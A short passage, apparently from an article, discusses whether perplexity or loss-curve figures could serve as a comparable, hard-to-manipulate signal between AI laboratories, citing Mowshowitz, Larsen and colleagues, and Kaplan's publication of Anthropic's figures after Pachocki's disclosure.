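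To be useful for this, a figure has to be comparable between laboratories, hard to manipulate and available before a rival has gained much of a lead. Perplexity currently has problems on all three counts. Mowshowitz points out that scores vary with the training data and with the tokenizer, which divides text into units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing all developers' models on the same texts. But laboratories might still manipulate their scores, and a figure that a laboratory publishes months after training a model would come too late for its rivals to respond.

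Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own figures. Kaplan did so four days later and described this as "responding in kind" to Pachocki. By Kaplan's account, one company's disclosure had encouraged another's, but either company could publish its loss curve without slowing its development of new models.
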